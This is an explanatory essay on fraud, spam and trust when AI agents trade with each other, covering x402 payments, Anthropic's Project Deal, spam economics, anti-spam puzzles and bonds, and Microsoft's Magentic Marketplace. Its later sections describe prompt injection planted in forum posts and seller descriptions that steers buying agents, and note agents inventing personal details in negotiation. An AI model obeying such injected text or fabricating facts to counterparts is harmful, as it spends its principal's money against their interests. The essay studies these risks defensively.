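# Fraud, spam and trust when software agents buy from and sell to other agents

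## How software agents buy from and sell to each other

In commerce, an agent is software built on an AI model that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It might search, negotiate or pay. A buying agent acts for the buyer and a selling agent acts for the seller. Programs have traded for people for decades in places such as stock exchanges and online auctions, but those programs follow fixed rules inside a market built for them. An agent that runs on a language model can read a product page or a stranger's message in ordinary language and act on it. It can therefore deal with sellers its developers never heard of, but anything a dishonest seller writes can also influence what it does.

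Companies have begun to use agents to sell, too. In the opinion article *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026) describe firms whose own agents handle customers and carry out transactions, and they see this as the start of exchange between agents. When both sides are software, a sale can happen with nobody watching, and a seller who finds a trick that works can repeat it on thousands of buyers at very little cost.

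### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a coffee importer tells its agent to find this morning's wholesale price of arabica beans and to spend no more than fifty cents on it. The importer, who is the agent's principal, may take no part after giving this instruction. The instruction can be a sentence typed into a chat window or a mandate, which is a signed record of what the agent may buy and within what limits.

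The agent then searches for a seller, which it can do with a web search engine or in a catalogue made for software. The *x402 Specification v2*, which describes a way for programs to pay each other over the web, includes one such catalogue, the Bazaar. Each entry gives a service's web address, its price, the account to pay and a few details about the provider. In open markets like this one, anybody can list a service and describe it however they please, as Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anduin*.

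Two protocols matter for the next step, making contact. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives a model a uniform way to find and call outside tools, such as a database or a booking system, without custom code for each. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a widely used standard. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) carries messages between two agents, which may belong to different firms. Roughly, an agent uses MCP to operate a tool and A2A to talk to another agent that has its own principal.

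Many online services post a price that the buyer can only accept or refuse, so there may be no negotiation. If the price is negotiable, the two agents exchange offers in plain language. Payment and delivery follow. Data such as the price of coffee arrives in the same second as the payment, whereas a bicycle has to be physically handed over. Finally, the buyer or its agent may rate the seller to help later buyers. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum family of blockchains, provides public registries for agents' identities and for such ratings.

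*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, divides the sequence into the broader stages of discovery, authorisation, execution and accounting. The finer division is more useful for studying fraud, because someone can cheat at contact or delivery as easily as at payment.

### How an x402 payment works

Most online purchases run over card networks such as Visa, and an agent can use a card as its principal would. But the fees make cards impractical for very small purchases. Jin and colleagues cite a standard American rate for online card payments of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which on a one-cent purchase comes to about thirty times the price. The money also takes one to three business days to reach the seller.

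x402 is a protocol for payments of this size. The buyer pays in a stablecoin, a digital token whose value follows a currency such as the dollar and which moves on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. The usual token is USDC, worth one dollar. The name x402 comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web set aside long ago and which hardly anybody used. Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, from the American cryptocurrency company behind the protocol, sets out the flow in eleven steps. Condensed, with details from the specification, they run as follows.

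1. The buying agent sends an ordinary web request for the resource it needs, in the importer's case the coffee price.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the token, the blockchain, the address of the seller's wallet (its account on the blockchain) and a time limit. The specification's worked example asks for 10,000 units of USDC, which is one cent, and allows sixty seconds.
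3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation. It names payer, recipient and amount, a start and an end time, and a long random number that works only once.
4. The agent sends the same request again with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server checks the authorisation or, more often, passes it to a facilitator, a service that does the checking for sellers. The facilitator confirms that the signature is valid, that the payer has the money, that the amount suffices, that the time window is open and that the details match the seller's terms. Then it simulates the transfer to see whether it would go through.
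6. The server prepares the answer, and the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and waits for confirmation. The facilitator also pays the network's fee.
7. The server returns the resource together with a record of the payment.

No person has to act between the first step and the last, and the buyer needs no account with the seller. The signature covers the recipient and the amount, so a facilitator cannot redirect the money or take more than the buyer authorised. The one-time number prevents a seller from charging twice on the same authorisation.

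The checks in step 5 only assure the seller that the payment is good. Nothing in the flow assures the buyer that the coffee price isn't a week old or made up. A buyer who pays by card can dispute the charge and may get the money back through a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment, but none of Coinbase's eleven steps offers an equivalent. The *x402 Specification v2* also doesn't cover managing the buyer's budget, so the importer's fifty-cent limit holds only if the agent's own software enforces it.

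### How much agents already buy

Agents that shop for consumers came into wide use in the autumn of 2026. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on 21 October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half. About a quarter of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with it, and the average purchase exceeded $200. Muse had passed 11 million users by 9 November, according to Ingham (2026) in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, and it launched in Britain later that month. OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, can also make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI released them in September to subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them to its $20 plan on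 2 December, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots are available on that plan worldwide, now including Britain and the European Economic Area.

Shopping agents mostly buy from ordinary retailers, whose websites are built for people, and a person still has a say at the checkout. Meta requires the user to approve each purchase separately, even if they have already connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI's Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT, also needs the user's approval, as Ortiz (2026) notes in *Dots opens up*. Most of the protections for human shoppers therefore still apply when an agent does the shopping. Meta has announced that it also intends to move to trade between agents. Zuckerberg told investors on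 a call that billions of Muses in a network could get more done for people and businesses by working together, and that business owners would be able to subscribe to a Muse with extra features.

x402 offers a view of trade in which the seller is a machine as well, because its payments leave a public record. Ramji and colleagues, researchers at Circle, the company that issues USDC, assembled a dataset of them in order to test Anduin, their method for rating sellers from payment histories. Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, a span of 157 days, they counted 66.1 million payments on 16 blockchains, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers. All these payments together came to $6.1 million. The median payment was one cent. For comparison, if 100,000 Muse users had each made a single purchase of $200, they would have spent more than three times as much. Yet x402 is by far the largest system of its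 kind, and the runner-up had handled about $270,000.

Of the 136,646 buyers in the dataset in the 90 days to 21 June, only 3,656 (2.7%) paid anybody through x402 in the following 30 days. About half of all buyer-seller pairs had only one payment between them. The dataset counts each wallet address as a buyer, and a firm can open a new address for every task, so the people behind the addresses may return more often than these figures suggest. But sellers see only addresses too, and the prospect of repeat business gives them little reason to deliver good work if a buyer will probably never return.

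Even the modest total may overstate the market. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, the main blockchain for the protocol. They classed 21% as fictitious because the money moved in a closed loop, and another 64% as internal to a group of linked wallets. Of the $44.1 million that moved, they could trace only $187,861 to identifiable services, although as much as $20.3 million may have been genuine. There also seemed to be few active sellers. More than 25,000 catalogue entries led back to 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself but not payments within linked groups, so their 66.1 million is best treated as an upper limit on real purchases.

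Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million payments on Base over 30 days in the summer of 2026 and found 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers. They interpret this as a market in small, repeated services. But five sellers for every buyer is unusual for a market, and owners who spread money across their own addresses would also produce that ratio.

The x402 record also provides little evidence about bargaining, because a server that posts a price and waits for a one-cent payment can run without an AI model.

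### Project Deal

The best-documented market in which agents represented both parties and haggled was a small one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified market among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they would sell or might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee received a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system. They had no fixed protocol for negotiation, and the humans could not step in or approve a deal.

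Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals in run A were real, and people brought in those goods and exchanged them afterwards. Participants did not know which run was real, or how the runs differed, until they had answered a survey about all four.

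Run A produced 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The goods included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the scores stayed close to 4. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service. The agents also made mistakes that a person would not. One bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned, and another chatted about moving into a new home, which it had made up.

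The comparison between models comes mainly from the mixed runs, whose deals nobody carried out. Participants with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. Anthropic found 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through each model, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle and a lab-grown ruby for $65 each, while Haiku sold the bicycle to the same buyer for $38 and the ruby for $35. A regression over all 782 deals in the four runs, which also accounts for the buyer's model, estimates that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Items offered by Opus were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference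 fell just short of statistical significance.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no measurable effect. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices, the difference could not be distinguished from chance. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard did not pay less.

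The people with the weaker agent did not notice that they had lost out. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and of Opus's at 4.05, and their satisfaction with individual deals did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. This group is too small to rule out that some people sensed a difference. The fairness scores are stronger evidence, and they make sense because someone who sells a bicycle for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

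Both models date from 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so the dollar amounts should not be applied to today's agents. The market also had almost every protection against fraud. Buyers and sellers were colleagues who met to hand over the goods, and Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was not especially competitive or adversarial. Project Deal shows that agents can trade competently for people who trust each other. But losses caused by unequal skill went undetected, which suggests that losses from deliberate deception might also go undetected.

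### Hidden quality

When buyers cannot judge the quality of what is on sale, a market works badly even if nobody lies. The economist George Akerlof showed this in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

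The coffee importer's problem has the same structure. Suppose half the sellers offer a fresh price, which is worth 10 cents to the importer and costs the seller 7 cents to supply. The other half offer a stale price, which is worth 2 cents and costs 1 cent. If the importer's agent could tell them apart, it would buy a fresh price for between 7 and 10 cents, and both sides would gain. It cannot, so it should pay at most the average value, 6 cents. At 6 cents, the sellers of fresh prices lose a cent on every sale and leave. Only stale prices remain, and the agent should now pay no more than 2 cents. Each fresh price that goes unsold is a lost trade that would have created 3 cents of value. With these numbers, sellers of fresh prices stay only if they make up at least five in eight sellers, because only then does the average value reach the 7 cents they need.

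Human commerce deals with this problem through brand reputation, reviews and legal recourse, but Ramji and colleagues argue that autonomous agents cannot use these efficiently. That may be too pessimistic for goods this cheap, because an agent could buy the coffee price from three sellers and compare the answers, which no one can do with used cars. But a test purchase is worth the money mainly when the buyer returns to the seller who passed, and the payment record shows very little repeat buying. Comparison also fails if the three sellers are one person using three names.

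### When cheating pays

Akerlof's sellers merely keep quiet about what they know. A fraudster decides whether to make an attempt, and the decision comes down to a comparison, the fraud profit condition. Cheating pays when

*p* × *G* > *c* + *F*

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *G* is the gain if it does. The cost of the attempt, *c*, covers writing the message, opening the account and paying any fee. *F* is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the cheat then loses, whether a fine, a deposit or future sales that a good reputation would have brought.

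If a fraud brings in $5 when it works, carries no risk of punishment, and takes a dollar's worth of a person's time per attempt, one attempt in five must succeed for the fraudster to break even. If an agent can make each attempt for a tenth of a cent, one success in 5,000 is enough. Email spam was worthwhile for the same reason, and cheap agents extend this to frauds that used to require a conversation. Requiring a deposit from sellers raises the success rate a fraudster needs. If the deposit is $10 and each attempt carries a 1% chance of losing it, the expected penalty is 10 cents per attempt, and the fraudster needs about one success in fifty to break even.

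Every defence against fraud in these markets has to change at least one of the four terms. A filter that discards suspicious offers lowers *p*, and a cap on what an agent may spend without asking lowers *G*. A charge for each message raises *c*. Deposits raise *F*, as do identities that cheats cannot abandon. If a seller with a bad record can return under a new name, *F* no longer includes the loss of future sales under the old one, and that part of the penalty falls to the price of opening another account.

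## Unsolicited offers and the cost of sending them

The simplest way to find a customer, or a victim, is to contact many strangers and wait for the few who answer. Email spammers have done this for decades, even though each attempt has only a tiny chance, *p*, of succeeding. Selling agents can do the same to buying agents, and they can write a different message for each one.

### What one spam campaign earned

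Spammers don't publish accounts, so for a long time the value of *p* was guesswork. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured it by interfering with a live campaign. The spam came from Storm, a botnet, which is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely. Storm's operators sent orders through some infected machines, the proxies, to others, the workers, which sent the emails. The researchers infected eight of their own machines to serve as proxies and altered some of the orders that passed through them. Workers still sent the spam to the same addresses, but the links now led to a copy of the advertised pharmacy, run by the researchers.

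Visitors to the copy could fill a shopping cart. If they clicked on the checkout, they got an error page and the researchers recorded a sale. Nobody entered a card number, so some of these sales might have fallen through on a real site. The researchers also screened out automated visitors, such as the programs security companies use to inspect links in spam.

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the workers were ordered to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million of them. These led to 10,522 visits and 28 sales worth $2,731.88, or one sale for every 12.4 million emails ordered. Because their proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's workers, the researchers estimated the whole botnet's pharmacy sales at about $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million a year if the campaign never paused. They warn against applying these rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is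 a small number to extrapolate from.

Another Storm campaign offered a free electronic postcard and asked recipients to install software to view it. The researchers had replaced the software with a harmless program, which one addressee in 265,000 ran. That is 47 times the rate of pharmacy sales.

### The break-even response rate

If penalties are negligible, the fraud profit condition simplifies to *p* × *G* > *c*, and a campaign breaks even when *p* = *c* / *G*. Kanich and colleagues cite a retail price of just under $80 for sending a million spam emails, so *c* is about 0.008 cents. The average order was $97.57, and online pharmacies typically paid about half of that to whoever brought in the customer, so *G* is about $48.80. The sender therefore needed one sale per 610,000 emails, and Storm's rate was one twentieth of that. A million emails earned about $3.90, so anyone who paid $80 to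 send them would have lost nearly all of it.

Yet Storm kept sending, and Kanich and colleagues think its operators were probably selling the drugs themselves. If so, they could send spam through the hijacked computers for free, and their main expense was paying two or three programmers. The researchers suspect the profit margin was thin enough for new defences to hurt the business. Other researchers later found that spam sellers had a weak point, because a few banks handled most payments for the goods they advertised.

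None of this includes the cost to the millions of people who bought nothing. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 in costs to others for each dollar of revenue. The true ratio may be higher, because the estimate compares American costs with worldwide revenue. The revenue figure is based on infiltrations like those Kanich and colleagues carried out, so it is not an independent check on their figure.

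### The same calculation for buying agents

The table compares Storm's emails with tailored offers from a selling agent. For the tailored offers, we assume that the agent pays a tenth of a cent to have a model look up a buyer and write the offer, and that the seller keeps $20 from a $200 purchase, which is about the average for purchases through Meta's Muse.

| Offer | Cost per message | Gain per sale | Break-even response |
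|---|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy email, at the retail sending price | 0.008 cents | $48.80 | 1 in 610,000 |
| The same drugs, tailored message | 0.1 cents (assumed) | $48.80 | 1 in 49,000 |
| $200 purchase, tailored message | 0.1 cents (assumed) | $20 (assumed) | 1 in 20,000 |
| One-cent data service, tailored message | 0.1 cents (assumed) | 1 cent at most | 1 in 10 |

To sell drugs profitably, the tailored message would have to work about 250 times as well as Storm's did, which may not be difficult. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) used newspaper reports from 2002 and 2003 to estimate that untailored spam typically got around one response per 33,000 emails. Buying agents in experiments have also tended to favour the first offer they receive, which rewards sellers for sending unsolicited offers.

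The last row suggests that spam is a poor way to sell the one-cent services that make up most x402 payments, unless the buyer returns many times. A sender trying to steal an agent's wallet or login details stands to gain far more from each success, so it can profit even if far fewer messages succeed.

Agents can also lower recipients' costs. If a small model can read and discard an offer for 0.02 cents, a person who takes three seconds to do so, and whose time is worth $20 an hour, spends over 80 times as much, or 1.7 cents. At one sale in 20,000, agents would spend $4 on reading for each $200 sale, where people would have spent $333. Spam can then be much less wasteful than in Rao and Reiley's estimate. But senders don't pay for the reading, so making it cheaper gives them no reason to send less, and an eighty-fold rise in volume would cancel the saving. A sender who reuses one template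 at Storm's retail price spends $80 on a million messages that cost their recipients $200 to read.

### Spam on a forum for agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought in March 2026, shows what strangers send to agents when posting takes little effort. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 120,811 accounts published 1.31 million posts in the 40 days to 9 March, and 10% of posts and 1.1% of comments were flagged as spam. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) describes one account that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes.

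Much of the unwanted material was broadly commercial. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), 64.1% of posts concern cryptocurrency, and 50,926 show signs of a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up an asset they own and then sell it. Another 9,247 posts contain prompt injection, text written so that agents reading it will treat it as an instruction. Examples in *When Agents Talk* (2026) include an offer of free access to Claude Opus 4.5 for all agents, and an instruction to run a command that would upvote posts with the agents' own credentials. The offer of free access resembles Storm's postcard in that the recipient pays nothing and only has to do something.

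Two accounts produced 7,179 hostile, manipulative or deceptive posts on 31 January, a few days before the site introduced a test to verify that a poster was an agent. It is uncertain who wrote them, because people can post through their agents' accounts with a simple script. The counts also come from a forum, where a post reaches only those who read it, and they do not give a value for *p*. They show that senders tried these tricks on agents within days, before there was much evidence that they would be profitable.

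### Cheap filters and cheap senders

Agents should be better than older software at recognising a bad offer. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, cite an estimate of more than 6 × 10²⁰ ways to disguise the word "Viagra" with odd spellings and spacing. Filters that searched for words could not keep up. A language model can read the disguised words, compare the offer with what its principal wants, and look up the seller. Doing all this costs less than the time a person would spend glancing at the subject line is worth.

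But the sender can buy the same model. Suppose a fraudster writes 10,000 versions of an offer and runs each through a copy of the filter that many buying agents use. At the prices assumed above, this costs $12. If one version gets through reliably and the fraudster sends it a million times, the testing adds about a thousandth of a cent to each message, much less than the 0.02 cents each recipient spends on reading it. Loder and colleagues cite internet providers who said that, even in the days of word filters, spammers sometimes adapted to a change within two hours.

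Filters work better when a sender cannot copy them and test messages against them. A filter that weighs the sender's record of completed sales is harder to fool than one that judges only the text, because a sales record takes more effort to fake than a message.

Spam may stay profitable even if most buyers have good filters. In test accounts that Kanich and colleagues set up, Gmail let about one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox and Hotmail let in none. The Storm botnet still made sales, and the researchers found many smaller mail systems that seemed to have no effective protection. Spam aimed at agents could likewise stay profitable if a minority of buyers filter it poorly.

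Merely reading a message can also be dangerous. If one message in 100,000 contained an instruction that tricked the agent into losing $50, the expected loss would be 0.05 cents per message, more than twice the assumed price of reading it. A buying agent can avoid this risk by ignoring unsolicited offers. The coffee importer's agent loses little by doing so, since it can search for a price when it needs one. This is probably the best policy for routine purchases, although it disadvantages honest new sellers and encourages spammers to move to the catalogues and web pages where agents search. Ling and colleagues traced many x402 catalogue entries to a few recipients, which shows how cheap it already is to fill a catalogue.

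### Computational puzzles

The alternative to filtering is to raise *c*. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a way to do this without charging money. Before sending an email, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle that took noticeable time to solve but hardly any to check. This would barely affect someone writing to a few friends, but a spammer would run out of computing time.

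Back (2002) describes the best-known version, Hashcash. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a random-looking string of ones and zeros. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and an arbitrary number, and calculates the hash. It keeps changing the number until the hash begins with a required count of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the work, so *k* zeros take 2ᵏ attempts on average, and 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient checks the answer with a single calculation.

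Because the address is part of the puzzle, a solution for one recipient won't work for another. The recipient keeps a list of used solutions so that nobody can reuse one, and the date allows old entries to expire. Back points out that an attacker could spend a year solving puzzles dated for the same day and then use them all at once to overwhelm a system. Adding a value that nobody can predict, such as the week's winning lottery numbers, would mostly prevent this.

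All this uses the sender's computing time and electricity. None of it goes to anyone else, and the sender can't get it back, even if the recipient is glad to get the message.

Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer costs about a dollar a day to run and allowed another dollar for profit. If the price of spam returned to its former high of 0.1 cents a message, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day, or 43 seconds of work per message. But spammers also steal computing time. If they controlled a million infected machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 messages per machine per day, or 346 seconds per message.

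The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, apart from mailing lists, which is well below either limit, but some honest senders sent far more. Laurie and Clayton studied a day's records from some 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers using stolen machines would have held up 13% of users in their busy hours.

Several replies tried to spare honest senders. Back (2004), in the mailing-list message *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis*, suggested requiring proof of work only for the first message to a new recipient, since much email passes between people who already correspond. He expected spam to continue but become more targeted, and conceded that online businesses would remain a problem because they often write to new customers. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that such schemes might change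 the numbers but brought many complications, and that puzzles could not be a complete solution. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring puzzles only for mail that a filter already suspects.

*Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006) ties the puzzle's difficulty to the sender's reputation. In the simpler of its two designs, a new address must do 350 seconds of work for each of its first 14 messages. If a filter flags none of them, the requirement falls to 10 seconds, but it returns to 350 as soon as the filter detects one spam message. A spammer gains nothing by returning under a new identity, because every newcomer starts at 350 seconds. This answers Laurie and Clayton's objection, but it assumes a filter that recognises at least 98% of spam. Such a filter could discard the spam it catches, so the puzzle mainly adds work to sending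 the small share it misses.

When both sides are agents, a six-minute wait annoys nobody, so the main concern is the price of computing. If processor time costs 2 cents an hour, a 346-second puzzle costs 0.19 cents, which raises the break-even rate for the $200 sale from one in 20,000 to about one in 6,900. A spammer using stolen computers would still pay nothing, while an honest buying agent that asks fifty sellers for a quote would spend nearly 10 cents on puzzles. That is trivial when buying a bicycle but far too much when comparing coffee prices.

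*Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work* (Camp and Liu, 2012) counts CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that tell people from programs, as a form of proof of work that requires human attention. These puzzles are useless where the honest participants are programs. Moltbook had to do the reverse and ask its posters to prove that they were agents, which does nothing to stop an agent from sending spam.

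Computational puzzles were a substitute for small payments when few people wanted electronic money. Agents can now pay a cent through x402, so a recipient could charge for reading a message. At one cent per email, Storm's operators would have needed a sale per 4,900 emails to break even, about 2,500 times their actual rate, and their stolen computers would not have reduced the fee. The money would at least have gone to the recipients. But a flat fee charges senders of welcome offers as much as senders of fraudulent ones.

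### Refundable bonds

Loder and colleagues designed the attention bond to avoid that. To reach someone, a stranger must first deposit a sum the recipient has chosen. After reading the message, the recipient either keeps the money or returns it. Contacts the recipient has already approved can write for free. Senders know what is in their messages, so those with worthwhile offers can expect to get their money back, while spammers can expect to lose it.

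Their economic argument compares the bond with a perfect filter, one that blocks every message the recipient would not want and no others. Let *s* be the value of a message to the sender and *r* its value to the recipient, and let *c*ₛ and *c*ᵣ be what it costs them to send and to read it. The message is worth sending, for the two of them together, if

(*s* − *c*ₛ) + (*r* − *c*ᵣ) > 0

Suppose an offer would earn the seller 10 cents after the cost of sending it, and would take up 2 cents' worth of the buyer's attention for no benefit. A perfect filter would block the offer, even though sending it would leave the two better off by 8 cents in total. If the seller instead posts a 5-cent bond that the buyer can keep, the seller gains 5 cents and the buyer gains 3. Bonds can therefore do better than a perfect filter under certain limited conditions.

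Agents make the scheme much more practical than it was in 2006, because software can set the price, post the bond and decide on the refund without involving a person. The effect on spam could be large. Suppose recipients keep a 5-cent bond from nine in ten spammers but only one in ten honest sellers. Adding the tenth of a cent it costs to write each message, the expected cost per message is 4.6 cents for the spammer and 0.6 cents for the honest seller. If a sale earns $20, the spammer needs one sale per 435 messages to break even, and the honest seller needs one per 3,300 or so. A bond of only 0.02 cents would pay for the agent's reading but would hardly deter anyone.

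The weak point is that the recipient decides whether to return the bond. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients can misstate their preferences to take money from senders. A person might return a bond out of courtesy, or to hear from a seller again. An agent told to save its principal money has little reason to return it, particularly when repeat business is rare, as in the x402 records.

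Bonds could also create a new kind of fraud. If someone ran 10,000 fake buying agents that advertised an interest in bicycles, and each attracted twenty offers a day with a 5-cent bond attached, the owner would collect $10,000 a day without reading any of them. A post on the weblog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* objected to attention bonds for email partly because they would be a constant source of fraud and scams and would cost billions of dollars to build. Cost is a weaker objection now that stablecoin payments are available, but fraud is a greater concern because fake identities are cheap.

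The incentives depend largely on who receives a forfeited bond. *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam* (Joseph and Thevaranjan, 2008) examines a bond that an intermediary holds and the sender loses if the recipient reports the email as unwanted. If the intermediary gave forfeited bonds to a charity, fake buyers would earn nothing from them, but real buyers would receive no compensation for reading spam. A seller could also still use fake buyers to make a competitor forfeit its bonds.

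## How sellers influence what a buying agent chooses

A buying agent may search for offers or receive them from sellers. It chooses among them largely by reading text, much of which sellers write.

On a large online marketplace, the agent sees a page of search results. Each listing has a title, a description, a price, a star rating and a review count, and some have a badge such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". The seller writes the title and description and sets the price. The platform orders the listings and awards the badges, although a seller can often pay for a higher position. Ratings come from earlier buyers, unless the seller has faked them. If the agent can talk to sellers, it also reads their messages, which can contain anything. On a seller's own website there is no platform, so the seller controls the reviews and badges as well.

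Often nobody but the seller can check a product's description. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that a selling agent competing for customers may readily call a product organic or fully waterproof when it isn't, and that the platform never learns the truth.

### Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market to test how buying agents cope with competing sellers. Every customer and every business had an agent. A customer's agent could search for businesses, message them and pay. A business's agent answered questions and sent order proposals listing items, quantities and prices. One version of the market had Mexican restaurants and another had contractors. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

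Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. The agent knew what the items cost on average, but it had to find out which businesses met every requirement and what they charged. The researchers scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and *P* is the price paid. If a dish costs $11 on average, *V* is $22. If the agent buys it for $10 at a restaurant that meets every requirement, the customer gains $12. If the customer asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

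When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches and work through pages of results. Even then, the commercial models did better than a simple rule that picks the cheapest business with the right items and ignores extra features.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to a hundred lowered welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but its results didn't improve. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads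 to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which fill the agent's working memory and may produce the first offers it receives. If so, anyone who floods a catalogue with listings can harm buyers without deceiving them.

### The first offer

Agents usually accepted the first proposal that arrived. It won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, while the third rarely won. The reported advantage of replying first was 10- to 30-fold. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the most willing to look further, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage that falls below the reported range.

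A buyer that takes the first offer can lose a considerable amount if the offers differ. If sellers' prices are spread evenly between $8 and $12, for example, the first offer will average $10 and the cheapest of three will average $9. Sellers also have less reason to lower their prices or improve their products if a faster reply wins more sales. Rewarding fast replies favours fraudsters in particular, because an agent with nothing to deliver doesn't need to check its stock before it answers.

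### Manipulation by model

The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed awards and certificates they didn't have, some invented reviews and customer counts, and some spread scare stories about competitors. Others used prompt injection. A basic version told agents to choose the business, and a stronger one faked an emergency to keep agents away from the business's competitors. The researchers measured the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that went to manipulative businesses.

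| Model of the buying agent | False credentials, invented popularity, scare stories | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version (1.6 payments, restaurants) |
| GPT-4o | More payments | Often all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially for credentials and popularity | Often all payments |
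| Qwen3-14B | Too few purchases to judge | Too few purchases to judge |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, but it was also one of two models that in some cases accepted the first proposal every time. An agent can recognise a trick and still fail to compare prices. A fraudster might therefore do better against such an agent by quickly making a plain, overpriced offer than by claiming a fake award.

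### Position, badges and wording

Magentic Marketplace covers a whole purchase, while other researchers have studied only the choice of product, varying one feature at a time. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They ran 500 random arrangements for each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, shuffling positions and badges and changing prices and ratings. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

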